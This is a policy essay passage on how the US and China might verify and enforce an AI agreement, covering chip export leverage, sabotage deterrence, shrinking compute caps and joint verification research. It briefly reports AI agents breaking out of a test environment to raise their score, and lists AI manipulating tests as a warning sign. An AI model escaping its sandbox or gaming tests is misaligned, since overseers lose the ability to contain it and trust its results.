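The United States already uses access to its chips as leverage, though not to enforce an AI agreement. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on exporting some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Officials now consider each licence application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the main conditions. Exporters must certify that there are enough chips for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States, and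 guard against unsuitable customers and remote users.

A stricter rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also introduces licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips will end up in China, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that issued the rule, says it should stop anyone from using rented computers abroad to get around the export restrictions.

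Cutting off a violator's access to chips deprives it of something it needs for further violations, and the United States can increase, reduce or reverse the penalty. But under the November rule, whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it is headquartered. A Chinese company would need the same licence whether or not China kept an AI agreement, so the rule gives China no reason to keep one.

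Suppose a state gains 50 from cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught. Inspectors must then detect at least 50/70, or 71%, of breaches to deter cheating. Now suppose chip access is worth another 30 to China. If the United States withdraws that access only after a breach, China loses 50 if caught, and the threshold falls to 50%. If China has already lost access, the threshold stays at 71%.

To use chips as a reward, Washington would have to restore some access, perhaps through licences it renews as long as inspections find no violations. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. The Treasury's head, Scott Bessent, has also led the AI talks with China, so in principle one department could bargain over both chips and AI. But many American officials want the restrictions mainly to preserve their country's lead, and they will not trade them for a promise.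 Chips already delivered would stay in China after a licence lapsed, so the United States would have to supply them gradually. American leverage will shrink as China makes more of its own chips. China could threaten to withhold rare earth metals, as it did during the trade dispute of 2025.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, proposes a broader version of the same idea. Wagman used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under the proposal, independent experts would judge whether states and companies meet agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access, and the others would face escalating costs. This could work well on mid-sized countries, which need foreign banks and suppliers, but it is less convincing for great powers. The task force suspended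 Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it. Wagman accepts that a US–China understanding is essential, but thinks only a wider coalition, such as the G20, could turn it into lasting pressure.

### Threats to disable a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They thought that fear of sabotage could deter such projects, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

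Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence by sabotage against its critics. They point out that a basic version needs no treaty, and that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily. They also think it would lead to better agreements, because wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. Sabotage has a clear advantage over suspension and embargoes because it can take away the gain from cheating before the cheater uses it.

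Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that stopping its own project is about as bad for a state as having a rival wreck it, since the state loses the project either way. The state may as well keep going and risk sabotage. In the notation used earlier, this means C is close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that raced ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response.

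In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns about false alarms. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence. American sabotage could then lead to retaliation. Each government might also strike early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. That is partly true, but a standing threat of sabotage makes a government more likely to answer a false alarm with an attack.

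Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how much time rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, thinks automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. A 14-day procedure is useful only if they are right. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that outsiders can watch for some level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI.

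It is also unclear how a state would react to losing a data centre. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that this depends on how much its armed forces rely on the AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. The United States would find it hard to make that commitment while expecting China to tolerate sabotage of Chinese data centres.

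Under the draft treaty, any party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may take what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. These must be a last resort and, except in emergencies, the party must first try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council. The attacker has to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the attacker may well sit on the council and could then veto any criticism.

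Scher and colleagues argue that writing these rules down makes the threat clearer and harder to misuse. Their precedents include the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but says that those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce the agreement. Fear could also make them too ready to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

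Better defences could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. Two RAND projects propose other ways to achieve stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) adds mutual restraint and assurance. A country that could survive its rival's lead would lose less by waiting for better evidence (a smaller M), and its rival would gain less by cheating, but nobody knows how to make a country resilient to a superintelligence.

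### Agreeing when to brake

Most of these responses come after a breach. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments instead agree on warning signs and on which steps in AI development would slow or stop when those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sudden progress towards biological or cyber weapons, and unusual increases in chip use. Verification would not have to be perfect, as long as detection was likely enough and the consequences serious enough to deter cheating.

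A state can report a warning sign without admitting wrongdoing, so its rival has less reason to treat the report as proof of bad faith. But governments would have to define each warning sign numerically. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to improve their score, which sounds very much like an attempt to manipulate a test. It is hard to say whether that should have stopped work at OpenAI, throughout the United States or in both countries.

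The most important question is whether a warning sign in one country should require only that country to pause AI development, or its rival too. If only the first country has to pause, its rival catches up, so the first country has a strong reason to hide the sign. If both have to pause, the leader loses less by reporting the sign, but the country behind has to stop because of something that happened in a foreign company. A joint pause seems more likely to produce honest reports. It would also need a fixed end date or an agreed test for resuming, because a country could otherwise report a vague warning sign whenever it wanted to slow its rival.

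### What AI analysis could speed up

AI systems could speed up the early steps the most. Software could rerun the mismatched record on several computers, compare the fault with thousands of earlier ones, and check whether the site's power use was normal that day. When the accused state sent its explanation, the software could within minutes compare it with years of declarations.

If this cut the technical check to a few hours and halved the four days for the visit and finding, the procedure would take about 10 days instead of 14. The chance of catching the six-week run in the earlier example in time, with monitors having a 20% chance of noticing it each week, would rise from 59% to 64%. Halving the eight days that governments have to explain themselves, approve the visit and open the site would raise it to 68%, but software cannot make governments act faster.

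Governments also have to decide whether an explanation is good enough and how much risk of punishing an innocent state they will accept. An AI system could estimate the chance of a breach, but the values of W and M are political judgements. Dong similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that verification can make deception harder, but that it would be naive to expect it to remove politics from decisions such as where to place red lines.

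A mismatch could still automatically trigger more sampling at the site and an order to preserve its stored data, since neither would do an innocent state much harm. Political leaders should decide whether to suspend the agreement. They should also decide on any use of force, in line with what Bessent said the two presidents had agreed in Shenzhen.

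## Keeping the agreement in force as AI changes

Even if nobody exceeds a cap on training compute for two years, developers will be able to build better models under it than they could when the agreement was signed, because they keep learning to do more with the same compute. To keep limiting the same capabilities, governments have to keep lowering the cap. Each reduction requires a new negotiation between states whose circumstances have also changed.

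### How a cap wears out

*The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running AI models to estimate that better methods make them about three times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, of roughly threefold and fourfold. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap one year after signing achieves what would have required a run three times as large at signing. The factor rises to nine after two years and 27 after three.

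Nobody knows the rate well. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at the number in its title. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so all these estimates use thin data. For a treaty, the differences between them matter a great deal:

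| Yearly gain | What a run at the cap achieves after two years, relative to signing | Time until 10^22 operations achieve what 10^24 did at signing | How often to lower the cap so that it never slips more than twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 6.6 years | 12 months |
| 3× | 9× | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 100× | 2 years | 3.6 months |
| 60× | 3,600× | 1.1 years | 2 months |

Better methods also weaken the limit on undeclared chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty lets people keep 16 H100s undeclared, and these would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years the same chips could do the equivalent work in a week.

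A cap might slow this progress, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements help mainly in large runs. An earlier estimate of the total gain over ten years was 22,000-fold, but the gain could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, for a tiny run of 10^16 operations. If nobody may train on a larger scale, developers lose the part of the gain that comes from scaling up. It is unclear how much they would lose at 10^24 operations, because the experiments stopped at 10^18.

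Even a fixed cap on training compute would slow the growth of effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of compute and how efficiently it is used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. With a fixed cap, it would grow only ninefold in two years, through efficiency gains alone.

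### What a training cap leaves alone

Developers can improve a model after training it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be about 3 × 10^22 operations, well within the 10^23 that the draft treaty allows for older models, though inspectors would have to approve the run. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97% of the large model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Dozens of existing models already exceed the draft treaty's cap, and developers could keep distilling from them for years.

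A model can also do better by reasoning at length before it answers, which uses more inference compute. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some tests, reasoning models were as big an advance as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Yet all existing rules with a compute threshold count only training compute, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

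*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a second threshold, so that rules might cover all models above 10^26 operations and also any model above 10^24 whose developer has trained it to benefit from long reasoning. That would close part of the gap, but to enforce the lower threshold, inspectors would need a chip count 100 times as accurate. The worst cases may be easier to catch. *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous amounts of reasoning take a lot of compute, they may be feasible only at large sites that inspectors already monitor.

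AI systems that do AI research could speed up all of this. If they compressed a year of threefold progress into three months, the yearly gain would be 81-fold, and a committee that met once a year would act far too late. There are some early signs of a speed-up. Epoch AI found that people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But a million virtual researchers may struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. And if the benefits of the best ideas appear only in large training runs, a cap on training would also slow automated research. Ho considers this argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

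### Ways of changing the rule

The simplest remedy is to write a falling cap into the treaty. If the cap shrinks to a third of its size each year and methods improve threefold, a run at the cap achieves the same amount every year. But negotiators have to guess the rate of improvement in advance. If methods improve tenfold a year, a run at the cap will achieve about 11 times as much after two years as it did at signing. If they improve only twofold, it will achieve less than half as much, and the parties will have given up useful work unnecessarily.

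Inspections must also become more accurate as the cap falls. If the cap starts at 10^24 operations, the number of H100s that inspectors can safely miss falls from 32 to three or four after two years, when the cap is a ninth of its original level. It seems unlikely that anyone could count that accurately in a country with a million chips, so the schedule would eventually have to stop or be replaced by another control.

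A technical body could set the thresholds using evidence instead of a guess. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would require only a few states to consent so that changes can be quick. But a state with a much better training method has a strong incentive to hide it, because the method is valuable and disclosing it would lower the cap. The parties could partly address this by comparing how much compute went into each model, which monitoring of declared sites would show, with how well the model performs in tests, which anyone can run on a model that is on sale. The comparison would show how fast methods are improving without revealing them, though it would miss improvements in models that developers keep to themselves.

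Governments are unlikely to let officials rewrite a treaty freely, but they might let the treaty body cut the cap by up to half each year and keep decisions on larger cuts for themselves. If efficiency triples and the body halves the cap each year, a training run at the cap would achieve 2.25 times as much after two years, compared with nine times if the cap stayed the same.

An expiry date makes it easier for a hesitant government to sign, but deterrence weakens as the date approaches. In an earlier example, an agreement was worth 5 a year to a state and its future years were worth 50 in total, so inspectors needed a 17% chance of detection to deter the state from cheating to gain 10. With two years left and no prospect of renewal, the remaining years are worth only 9.5 and inspectors need a 51% chance. In the final year they need 67%. Governments that want an expiry date should therefore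 settle the renewal well before that date.

Rules based on tested abilities would cover training, fine-tuning and reasoning together, because the tests measure the abilities that governments fear. But testers can examine a model only once it exists. *The Closing Window* notes that nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and that ordinary training creates many copies. Tests may work better as a trigger for lowering the cap. If a model trained within the cap reached an agreed score on, say, automating AI research, the cap would fall at once for everybody.

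The parties could also restrict research to slow improvements in methods, as the draft treaty does. *The Closing Window* says they would probably need some restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests interviewing researchers regularly. However, researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state may be no more willing to open a classified research programme to inspectors than a military data centre. Inspectors would also learn little from interviews about research done by AI systems.

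### Why each revision reopens the bargain

Suppose one state's methods have improved ninefold since signing and the other's fourfold. Dividing the cap by nine returns the first state to its original capability but leaves the second with less than half of what it had. Dividing the cap by four returns the second state to its original capability but lets the first do 2.25 times as much as it could at signing. No single cap restores the original deal for both. Separate caps could, but the state with better methods would have to accept the lower one and show its rival how far ahead it was.

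A state whose consent is necessary can also ask for something in return, such as chips or lower tariffs, and opponents at home get another chance to attack the agreement. Daley predicts that politicians will fight over questions such as when better training methods make a compute threshold obsolete. Negotiators could limit these problems by deciding at the start which numbers the technical body may change without going back to legislatures, and by keeping the existing cap in force during any dispute.

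### When the parties change

A party that pulls ahead may lose interest in the agreement. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. An AI agreement loses that basis once one side expects its lead to become permanent, and a revision clause won't restore it.

A change of government can help or hurt an agreement. In 1993 the Clinton administration extended an American pause in nuclear testing, Russia and Britain followed, and talks on a full test ban began in January 1994 (Goldblat, 2021). The Acronym Institute reports that France and China then had domestic reasons to keep the talks from concluding before 1996. France wanted to keep the option of testing until it had elected a president in May 1995, and China wanted to continue testing. An AI agreement signed in early 2027 would face a new American president two years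 later. At threefold a year, its cap would have slipped ninefold by then, giving the new president a reasonable excuse to call it a bad deal.

Countries and companies outside the agreement become more important over time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Better training methods would also let more competitors catch up, because they would need fewer chips. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips when the agreement is signed would need about 11,000 two years later and 1,200 after four years, which many countries and companies could afford.

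The United States and China could probably persuade or pressure most countries to join, but they would need to do so early. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and that more countries may drift away from both powers. The agreement should also say what happens if an outsider exceeds the cap. Otherwise, each party has to worry that the other will use the outsider as an excuse to leave. Requiring the parties to consult each other first, and to raise the cap for both if they raise it at all, would at least keep them from restarting the race against each other.

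### Starting before there is trust

Experts can test verification methods long before governments are ready to sign an agreement. The best precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before the test-ban treaty of 1996. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an insider's account, describes how two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided after an expert meeting in 1973 that occasional conferences would achieve nothing and that the experts needed a standing group with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one on 22 July 1976, and it first met eleven days later. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

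They started small, with analysts reading earthquake recordings by eye and sending short bulletins by telex. The first global test followed in 1984. The second, in 1991, collected data from 60 stations in 34 countries for 42 days, according to a United Nations report. Data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results, so no country had to rely on another's analysis. A third test began in January 1995, during the treaty negotiations, and served as a prototype for the final system.

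Two features of these tests would suit AI monitoring. Each station routinely sent a brief description of every signal and the full recording only on request, which is close to what designers want from a data centre. The experts also practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so nobody had to reveal anything about a weapon. AI experts could likewise practise on a public model without revealing secrets.

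But the group took eight years to reach its first global test. If training methods improve threefold a year, they would improve more than 6,000-fold in that time. Daley also notes that the group worked within established arms control institutions, which AI lacks. A faster version would need a standing mandate, so it wouldn't have to seek permission for each experiment. It would also need to involve companies from the start, because they own the chips and employ most of the people who understand them. It could borrow a few racks of chips in each country, have one team hide an undeclared job among ordinary work while another looks for it, and repeat the exercise every few months with better equipment. A 42-day trial, like the one in 1991, could cover a whole six-week training run.

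*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as well suited to joint work between rivals. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about technical cooperation in general, because joint work might give away a lead, and even a few months' lead could be valuable. It treats non-technical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, as less risky. The risk of working together on verification falls somewhere between the two. A network tap reveals nothing about how to train a better model, but a red team that learns how to get past one also learns something about espionage.

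Governments could take small steps alongside the experiments, starting with the incident alerts described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Next they might exchange lists of their largest data centres, then let the other side put a tap on one unimportant site. They should choose steps they can undo, such as installing a tap or putting chips in storage, because a state can't take back a secret once a rival has learned it. A list of large sites can't be taken back either, but it reveals little that satellites have not already shown.

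### What American and Chinese researchers propose

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues, twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe. They start from past cooperation between the United States and China and ask how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked. They describe three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they consider complementary. Natural examples would be inspector visits, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps.

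Their proposals for the present concern research more than treaty terms. They want the two countries to develop verification methods in a way that both can trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements will take more testing and the involvement of governments and companies. The paper sets no cap and no timetable, and it commits neither government to anything. But researchers from both countries have agreed on a list of options, which gives officials somewhere to start. (Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann also worked on the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.)

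Others want governments to take up this work directly. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear history to argue for preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Panda also proposes an exchange between verification experts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that joint research on AI governance grew while cooperation on policy broke down.

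### Will either government accept limits?

Sceptics think this preparation is for an agreement that will never come. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay says binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible right now. It recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the two talk where that helps. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports a related doubt from Vice President Vance. Asked in an interview whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

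Verification could in principle address Vance's doubt, which was about what China would do, but it can't persuade a government that simply wants to win. The sceptics are probably right about the next year or two, and *The Closing Window* agrees that leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today. But it notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them under the START treaties despite deep distrust, and argues that leaders might do so again if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe.

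There are some signs of political movement toward an agreement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. But MIRI wants a halt and chose quotations that support its case, and a speech about global governance does not commit China to admitting American inspectors. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Many of them may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and they might object to foreign inspectors even more than to AI.

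Parallel national measures would be cheaper and could start at once, but neither side would be sure what the other was doing, so the measures would not last long if one side seemed to be falling behind. They would be more useful if each country based its rules on records that the other could later check.

The nuclear test ban gives some support to both the sceptics and their critics. The treaty has not entered into force thirty years after it opened for signature, and the United States and China are among the states that have not ratified it. But its network of sensors has been monitoring for nuclear explosions even without the treaty in force.
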